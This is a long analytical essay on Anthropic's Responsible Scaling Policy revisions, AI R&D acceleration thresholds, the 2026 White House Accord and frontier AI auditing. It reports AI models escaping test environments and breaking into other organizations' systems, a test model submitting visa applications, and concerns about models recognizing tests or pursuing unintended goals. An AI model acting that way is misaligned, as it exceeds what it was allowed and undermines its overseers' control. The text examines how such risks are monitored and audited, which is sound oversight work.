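A more serious problem was the sixfold safety buffer required by the 2023 policy, which was meant to ensure that tests gave a warning while models were still well short of a dangerous level. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this margin, and it conceded that its methods could not predict one with confidence. The number had made the policy look rigorous, but nobody knew how to check it. Version 2.0 removed the buffer and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six.

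Anthropic had also misjudged which abilities would matter. The first version of the policy tied stricter safeguards to "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3, and made it a checkpoint that prompted further tests.

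In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it reached the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities don't appear in neat groups. Two months later it used ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, so the ASL-4 tests would have been due at about the time it dropped the commitment.

### The third level

ASL-3's protections against misuse were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable.

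This is the best evidence that the policy changed the company's behavior. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, thinks Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards) without something like the policy. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partners offering the models on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. Any of these groups might otherwise have prioritized different work. Karnofsky is less certain that the result justified all the effort.

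Anthropic also takes some credit for its rivals' frameworks and for the classifiers against biological weapons that some rivals later added. It probably deserves that credit, though the rivals had their own reasons for acting.

The security half of ASL-3 is harder to assess because Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it declared the requirement met. On 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this.

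Anthropic activated ASL-3 without proof that its models were dangerous. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, either, because answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than growing one. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

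Adding safeguards as a precaution was a sensible response to this uncertainty. But it gave Anthropic a weak argument for asking governments and competitors to do the same, and supporting that request had been one purpose of the thresholds.

### RAND's five security levels

The higher safety levels would have required much better protection for model weights. The usual scale for measuring this protection comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, and defines each security level by the kind of attacker it should stop.

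| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| **SL2** | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| **SL3** | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| **SL4** | A leading state cyber agency on a routine operation | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
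| **SL5** | One of the most capable state agencies, treating the theft as a top priority | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's levels are separate from Anthropic's, so ASL-3 does not mean SL3. Under the EU Code of Practice, companies should be able to resist an attacker about the size of the one in the SL3 row. Anthropic's old ASL-4 security standard corresponded roughly to SL4.

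RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic quoted this in 2026 to explain why it could not keep promising to meet whatever its highest safety levels might require. It rejected the option of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, because it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy.

### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

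Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The table follows Williams and Freund's comparison with the earlier policy.

| Provision | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pausing if safeguards are not ready** | Promised, with an escape clause | Dropped |
| **ASL-3 protections** | In use | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| **Security against state-level thieves** | Promised for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
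| **Radiological and nuclear weapons** | Covered | Removed |
| **Sabotage by AI systems** | No separate category | Added |
| **Matching a competitor's better safeguards** | No commitment | A "significant effort", if the cost is comparable |
| **Public roadmap and regular risk reports** | None | Required |

Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any already in place. Where it previously started from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors lagged, it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

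The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as firm commitments, though it says it will try not to lower goals merely because it missed them. One goal from February was to have an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The company had compared an automated system with the results of bounties it ran between April and September. The goal was at least measurable, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

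Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. They cover all its public models and some that it uses only internally, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The August *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument much like a safety case. Its chapter on misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

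Anthropic may still go ahead with a model on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks. If this argument plays a major role, the report must discuss competitors' safeguards, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve it. The policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when the total risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. This should make it easier to see risk accumulating as companies release models in turn, though it doesn't prevent the accumulation.

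The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that the public can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it has crossed the threshold for automated research. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their findings. Neither they nor their organization may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

### From requirement to recommendation

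Anthropic turned a requirement into a recommendation in its rules on automated AI research. AI that speeds up the development of better AI could bring every other danger sooner, so Anthropic had set two thresholds. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress as a whole.

If a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, it announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage.

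Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4 and kept a single threshold based on AI R&D-5. The affirmative case became a recommendation that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" at the new, higher threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that a developer at this threshold show that its model won't significantly help even state-backed attackers, that insiders up to the chief executive can't misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first of these would probably require security close to SL4. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, central records of all important AI development, systematic checks of its models' behavior, better internal attacks on its safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. These plans are useful and fairly specific, but Anthropic could carry out all of them and still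 not know whether the model was safe enough to use.

### Defining "dramatic"

The new threshold also needed clarifying. Version 3.0 set it at AI that could "compress" two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to the pace of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers, which can double without doubling the pace. Version 3.1, in April, specified that it meant the pace of progress.

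In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, so their combined effect grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, making the combined effect grow 9² = 81 times.

In July, version 3.4 dealt with a further problem. Let r be the current rate of progress, h the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and c the rate that Anthropic would expect today without AI's help. The doubling now has to satisfy both

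r ≥ 2h and r ≥ 2c

Suppose AI research has become so hard that, without AI's help, progress would run at half its old pace. If AI restores the old pace, r is twice c but only equal to h, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and that the trend points to even faster progress. Alternatively, a model meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

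Other changes since February tightened some requirements and loosened others. In April, version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 let Anthropic share a completely unredacted risk report with as few as 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, but required it to disclose when it had cut something from the public version. Version 3.4 was the ninth version in less than three years and appears to have still been current in early December.

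### Reaching the threshold

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version, thought the public version understated the acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean growth of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times at a factor of two. No existing measurement of AI progress is precise enough to make that difference meaningful.

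METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) leaned toward thinking that they had, based on the published evidence. She works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and had not seen the private material.

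Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for AI that accelerates research, but it makes the evidence hardest to publish when the public most needs it.

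Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and Zinner traces the question through its filings. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain.

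It makes sense to count expected progress, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time test results show it. But outsiders haven't seen the forecast, so they can't check it. It is also unclear which rules now apply. Outside review and two of the policy's commitments about competitors depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or in one case is about to have one, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

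Under version 2.2, a model at AI R&D-5 would have needed at least ASL-4 security before Anthropic could proceed. That rule might not have applied yet, since it covered existing models rather than expected ones, but it probably would have applied soon.

### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay would last at least six weeks, possibly longer, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. More than 100 technical employees moved to safety and security work, although smaller research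 projects continued, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The policy doesn't appear to have required it either, though version 3.1 had made clear that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought it should. The company paused briefly, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, because of two of the concerns the old policy had been written to address.

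Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. As in version 3.0, Anthropic does a modest amount alone and recommends much more for everyone.

### The argument for the rewrite

Anthropic mainly argues that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The total risk could then rise even though Anthropic's own models became safer. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

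Karnofsky adds that the old requirements were already distorting the company's work. ASL-3 had been a difficult goal that teams could plan for. With ASL-4, they could pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope that models would not reach the threshold soon. He saw no way to withstand state attackers within about two years without halting AI development or slowing it severely. Even ASL-3 may have led the company to focus too much on preventing the theft of model weights and too little on ordinary security improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

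The policy also put pressure on the people assessing risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so everyone had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure. This is a general hazard when a company must both measure a danger and bear the consequences of what it finds, and it may be the strongest argument for the change.

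He also rejects the idea that Anthropic could have led other companies into a joint pause. If Anthropic had paused, some developers close behind would have treated it as an opportunity. A company that stopped while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous might also have looked alarmist and made governments less likely to listen.

Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. He therefore wants company policies to lead to more practical safeguards that legislators can later copy. Although he helped devise the anticipatory approach, this is an argument for codifying practice, and it fits the history of California's two frontier AI bills.

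### The objections

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *responsible scaling policy v3*, recalls Anthropic employees saying in conversation that the policy might change as the company learned more, but never that it depended on competitors adopting something similar. The commenter calls the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive".

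The escape clause weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Anyone who read the policy closely could see that the promise had limits, but Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

Williams and Freund's larger worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, and a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. Admitting high risk in a report while defending a release will not have the same effect. Other developers may also copy the weaker promises without adding roadmaps or risk reports.

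They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. They also argued that if competition was the problem, the company should have pressed harder for regulation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly answers that last point by proposing a law with risk assessments, mandatory testing and limits on the pace of development. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

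Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more favorable as they studied it. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic would never have kept the promise. But if there was even a modest chance that it would have, Anthropic gave up something that a roadmap does not replace.

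### Premature, or binding on too few firms?

Anthropic's success in writing requirements ahead of practice varied by requirement. The approach worked when the goal was specific and within reach. ASL-3, for example, was demanding when Anthropic wrote it, and the company met it in less than two years.

The capability thresholds were premature because nobody could measure well enough whether a model had crossed them. Making them binding on more companies would not have helped, since a regulator would have faced the same inconclusive biology tests and the same factor of 1.97. Rewriting the definitions was a reasonable response. But Anthropic writes the thresholds, decides whether it has crossed them and bears the burden if it has, so outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a weakening that suits the company. Anthropic can also change its policy whenever its board agrees, unlike OSHA, which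 could hardly revise its exposure limits at all.

The requirement for state-level security was partly premature and partly more than one company could meet alone. SL5 needed government help regardless of what competitors did. SL4 looks more achievable, but meeting it would slow a developer down, which would matter much less if every developer had to meet it too.

Pausing, by contrast, required no new technology. A company can stop a large training run at any time, and an inspector with enough access could confirm that it had. The promise to pause was a problem because it bound only one company in a close race. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". Securing a model against a state could take years. The carmakers of 1970 all faced the same legal target, but no AI developer is required to meet the one Anthropic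 recommends for the industry.

The episode provides little evidence on whether a company would keep a voluntary promise to pause under real pressure, because Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to pause. The November delay shows only that a company may choose a short pause when it controls the terms.

Version 3.4 keeps two conditional promises to delay development. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Both promises require good evidence about what other companies have built and how well they protect it, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough.

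## The White House Accord and auditing before a standard exists

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on frontier AI safety. Before then, Anthropic had recommended its strictest safeguards to the industry, but companies were free to ignore them. The accord commits all six companies to the same four layers of checks, including an outside auditor, but each company writes its own safety standards. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, a month before those standards are due.

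### The four commitments

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The White House now lists SpaceX instead of xAI, which has become SpaceX's AI division. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised four things:

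1. **Internal controls** that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must stop models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work as intended and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
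3. **An external auditor or evaluator** that independently assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Banks have long organized their risk management in similar layers, and some AI companies were already doing parts of this. Anthropic, for example, had let METR read the private version of its August risk report. SaferAI's scoring showed that the best governance provisions in company frameworks went far beyond the typical ones. So the accord codifies a structure that companies know how to build, although few had promised all of it.

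The clause about hacking responds to a series of incidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalizing self-regulation and reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense. If Congress does so, any gaps in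 the accord could carry over into the statute, where they would be much harder to fix.

The four commitments have many gaps. They set no limit on acceptable risk, and they send the auditor's findings to the board rather than the public. They also leave important words undefined, such as "unintended". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first case for the administration's AI task force was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Anyone can fill in a visa form, so the model may not have hacked anything, and whether its use of the system was "unintended" depends on whose intentions count.

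### The December deadlines

The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for putting the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and helps run its working group on the accord. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

At that meeting it also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's three areas, including "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites, although its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports.

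The accord contained no dates, but the task force agreed on some with the companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports these dates from the White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
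| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The pledges are still voluntary, and as of 6 December the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", and it does add a little. If the companies disclose whom they have hired, anyone can check in January which of them kept that promise.

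The December wording also makes the auditor's job less clear. In September, the auditor was supposed to assess whether a company's controls worked. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm that monitors the models is itself one of the controls, so someone else should audit its work. The wording may just be loose, but the contracts will have to specify one job or the other.

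The description of how models access systems also changed, from "unintended" ways in the September text to "unexpected" ones in the December statement. If a company's models have already escaped from several test environments, it would be hard to call another escape unexpected, even if it was unintended.

### Hiring the auditor first

There are good reasons to hire an auditor before the standards exist. Negotiating access to confidential systems takes time, and an auditor can start by recording which controls a company already has. An experienced auditor might also point out that nobody could check whether the company had met a draft standard. OSI's designers would have benefited from such advice before governments mandated their protocols.

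But an auditor who helps write a standard will later judge its own work. A company could avoid this by hiring one firm to advise and another to audit, if it can find two competent firms in the 28 days between the announcement and the deadline. It also has to choose them before it knows exactly what they will examine, so it may not know what expertise they need.

The board's review also comes early. The committee is supposed to meet by 31 January, the day the minimum standards are due. Unless the auditor works unusually fast, the directors will be able to confirm little more than that the company has hired people and written documents.

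The order would matter less if someone other than the companies wrote the standards. An accountant who audits a company's books applies accounting rules that the company did not write, so investors can compare the results with those of other companies. Under the accord, each signatory sets its own minimum, and the auditor assesses whether the controls are operating "as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. The auditor can therefore establish that a control exists and that staff followed it, but not that it is good enough, because the only standard to judge it against is the company's own.

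### One control, written two ways

Suppose a company wants to keep models under test away from the internet. It could write the control in either of these ways:

- **Version A:** "We take appropriate measures to keep models inside their test environments."
- **Version B:** "Test environments block all outgoing connections except to addresses on an approved list. Before each test, a script tries 50 addresses that are not on the list. If any of them responds, the test does not start."

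Under version A, the auditor can confirm that the company took some measures and that its staff considered them appropriate. A second auditor might disagree with the first, and neither could prove the other wrong. If a model later escapes, the company can say that appropriate measures sometimes fail.

Version B gives the auditor something to count. Suppose the company ran 2,000 tests in three months, and the auditor picks 60 at random and finds a clean script result for each. If 5% of all the tests had skipped the check, the chance of drawing 60 clean ones would be

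0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that the company skipped the check in fewer than 100 of the 2,000 tests. Since the records are digital, a program could also go through all 2,000, and the auditor could try some other addresses.

Even with a perfect result, the approved list might include a server that forwards traffic to the rest of the internet. The company could also have written a control that is just as testable but nearly useless, such as running the script once a year with a single address. If the script ran on schedule, an auditor would have to report that this control was operating as intended.

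Worse, the careful company may end up with the less flattering report. If it adopts version B and its staff forget the script 12 times in 2,000 tests, the auditor will list 12 exceptions, while a rival that checks once a year will have none. A company that writes its own criteria therefore has a reason to make them vague or easy to meet, much as SB 53 may encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks.

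A good auditor can reduce this problem by comparing the client's standards with something else, such as the EU Code of Practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against its published policies, the law and the industry's best practices. It also recommends that auditors be free to define their own metrics instead of only validating the company's. INCITS 594, a US standard in preparation, could eventually give auditors a common text. The accord doesn't prevent any of this, but a client that wants only the minimum doesn't have to pay for it.

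### Auditors want rules for auditors

Some of the clearest criticism of the accord comes from people who audit technology companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the commitment to outside assessment but objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

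In one of her examples, a developer hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls. The firm agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and writes a favorable report. If the main risks lie outside that scope, customers may still take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. In another example, an evaluator finds a serious security weakness, and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. If the evaluator gives in, the board committee never learns how serious the weakness is.

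Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent review of the auditors' work. She also points out that audits need two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, and traditional auditors know how to examine governance and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

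The second complaint is that careless auditors can undercut careful ones on price. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary published by Federal News Network, argues that a credible market would prevent this as well as protect the public. If a thorough audit cost $2 million and a superficial one cost $200,000, a firm that insisted on thorough work might lose the client, because either audit would satisfy the accord.

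These critics would profit from the rules they propose. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and an accreditation requirement would bring it customers and hinder new competitors. A small research group that is very good at attacking models might struggle to get accredited. Desai herself warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers. Still, the complaint is correct. The accord uses the word "independent" without defining it, and even the EU Code, which does define it, leaves some doubt about evaluators who take a fee from the developer.

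Other criteria for AI audits are starting to appear. Desai mentions a joint offering from AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, and the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. It combines a SOC 2 examination, a common audit of a technology company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. It is designed for companies that sell agents to businesses, so it covers only part of what a frontier developer does, but at least the client doesn't write the criteria.

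### Four levels of assurance

Eight months before the accord, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend on how much an auditor sees and how much they must take on trust.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Scope | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
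| **AAL-2** | More access to non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| **AAL-3** | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted | The relevant systems, processes and risks of the whole company | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | As for AAL-3, at the highest level of confidence | Not yet feasible |

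AAL-1 is more demanding than the word "baseline" suggests. Most outside assessments in early 2026 relied on public information and publicly available products, so they fell short of the best current practice. The accord doesn't mention levels, and an auditor could fulfill it with work that doesn't meet AAL-1.

At higher levels, auditors might need to interview staff and see a model's internal workings, its training records, and the company's computing allocation and governance records. Companies will reasonably worry about leaks. The paper suggests borrowing methods from other fields, such as letting only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could summarize or analyze the material without revealing it to the auditors.

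The proposed scope is also wider than the accord's. It covers misuse, unintended behavior, information security (including theft of a model) and social harms such as addiction to AI. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which are dangers a model might create, but none of its four commitments specifically addresses theft of the model itself. Under the paper's proposal, auditors would also examine the whole company, including AI systems that only staff use, because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

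An audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, do extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated tools to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. A company that hires an auditor by 31 December could be starting such an arrangement, but it could also end up with a single report on models it has already replaced.

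The top level is so difficult because the auditor has to detect what a company might be hiding. Suppose a developer's records account for 93% of its computing power last year. The other 7% might have been lost to repairs and idle machines, or used to train a model it never disclosed. An AAL-1 auditor could accept the company's explanation, but an AAL-4 auditor would need evidence that did not depend on the company's honesty. The paper calls for research to make the two highest levels feasible and affordable, and for the leading companies to pilot AAL-3 audits early and AAL-4 audits later.

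The people behind the proposal have interests too. Contributors come from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models; UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products; and AIUC. According to the paper, contributors do not necessarily agree with all of it.

### Would companies climb the ladder?

One document can describe what auditors do now, what they should do next and what nobody can do yet, as long as it requires only the first two. The Orange Book took this approach for computers, and most customers settled for its lower grades. One advantage of the AAL scale is that developers can reach a higher level without building a different product. They mainly have to give auditors more access, and their customers don't have to put up with a less convenient system.

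A deeper audit costs the developer more, requires it to reveal more and risks a worse report, but earns no extra credit under the accord. Companies will therefore most likely stop at AAL-1 or below. They may even advertise the audit, because a customer who sees "independently audited" will seldom ask how deep it went.

The levels are also easy to misread because they are ratings of the audit, not the company. An AAL-4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible, while a safe company might have only an AAL-1 audit. If buyers treat a high level as a safety rating, companies will have a reason to seek that level without fixing the problems auditors find.

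Someone therefore has to give companies a reason to move to a higher level. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments require frontier developers bidding for public contracts to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, and insurers may want a serious audit first. Another option is to tie the required level to what a company's models can do. The accord's terms are the same for Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, as for Anthropic, which announced in November that it had reached its threshold for accelerating AI research. A requirement for AAL-2 could reasonably start with developers in Anthropic's position, since the paper considers that level a near-term goal for them.

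Setting a date for AAL-3 would be riskier. If the date came before the methods were ready, auditors would be under pressure to relabel AAL-2 work as AAL-3, and few outsiders could tell. It would be safer to make AAL-3 compulsory only after different auditors had tried it on the same company and reached similar conclusions.

### A FINRA for AI

An industry-run body could also set common standards. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The idea was not new, but in *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), Constellation Research expected his support to give it much more weight.

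In Hassabis's plan, the body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. Developers would voluntarily submit those models up to 30 days before release and work with the body to resolve any problems. The assessments would focus on cybersecurity, biological threats and other areas of elevated risk. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. The body would also promote best practices for security and for the technical documents that companies publish with their models.

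The EU Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. A developer that submitted its model 30 days before release would then have about two days to fix whatever the evaluators found, so any serious problem would delay the release.

The plan's main attraction is speed. The body would update its evaluations regularly, drawing on companies, government and outside auditors, and could replace a test within weeks of researchers finding a better one, whereas an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write. But a new test might show that several members' next models were unsafe to release, which would give those members a reason to delay adopting it. The plan would be stronger if the government's experts could add a test without the companies' consent.

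The same concern applies to everything else the body would do, because the companies it regulated would help write its rules. In 1969, the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. Members of an AI body could similarly agree on tests that they all already pass, and they would outvote any member that wanted stricter ones.

FINRA limits this danger in ways that would be hard to copy. Nearly all firms that sell securities to the American public must belong to it, and the SEC has to approve most of its rules. It also has about 3,000 member firms, so it can discipline any one of them without risking much of its budget. A body with six members would depend on each for a large part of its budget, and under a voluntary scheme an unhappy member could leave.

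The companies do have a good argument for collective rules. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could prevent a competitive "race to the bottom". Anthropic had just weakened its own promises partly because its rivals had made no equivalent ones, and a common rule would ease that problem. The companies also know more about their models than anyone else, and the EU's experience suggests a government office may struggle to hire enough people to keep up.

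*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a different body, which would regulate the auditors instead of the developers. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would be a nonprofit that could move as fast as the private sector and take away an auditor's accreditation, but the government would have final approval of its standards. This would answer most of Desai's objections to the accord, but auditors would still need a safety standard for the models from somewhere else.

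The Trump administration seems open to the industry's version. Daws (2026) reported in October, in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, that Clayton might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. No such organization appears to exist yet. Unless the signatories' regular meetings produce a shared text by the end of January, the first auditors will work from six different sets of standards.
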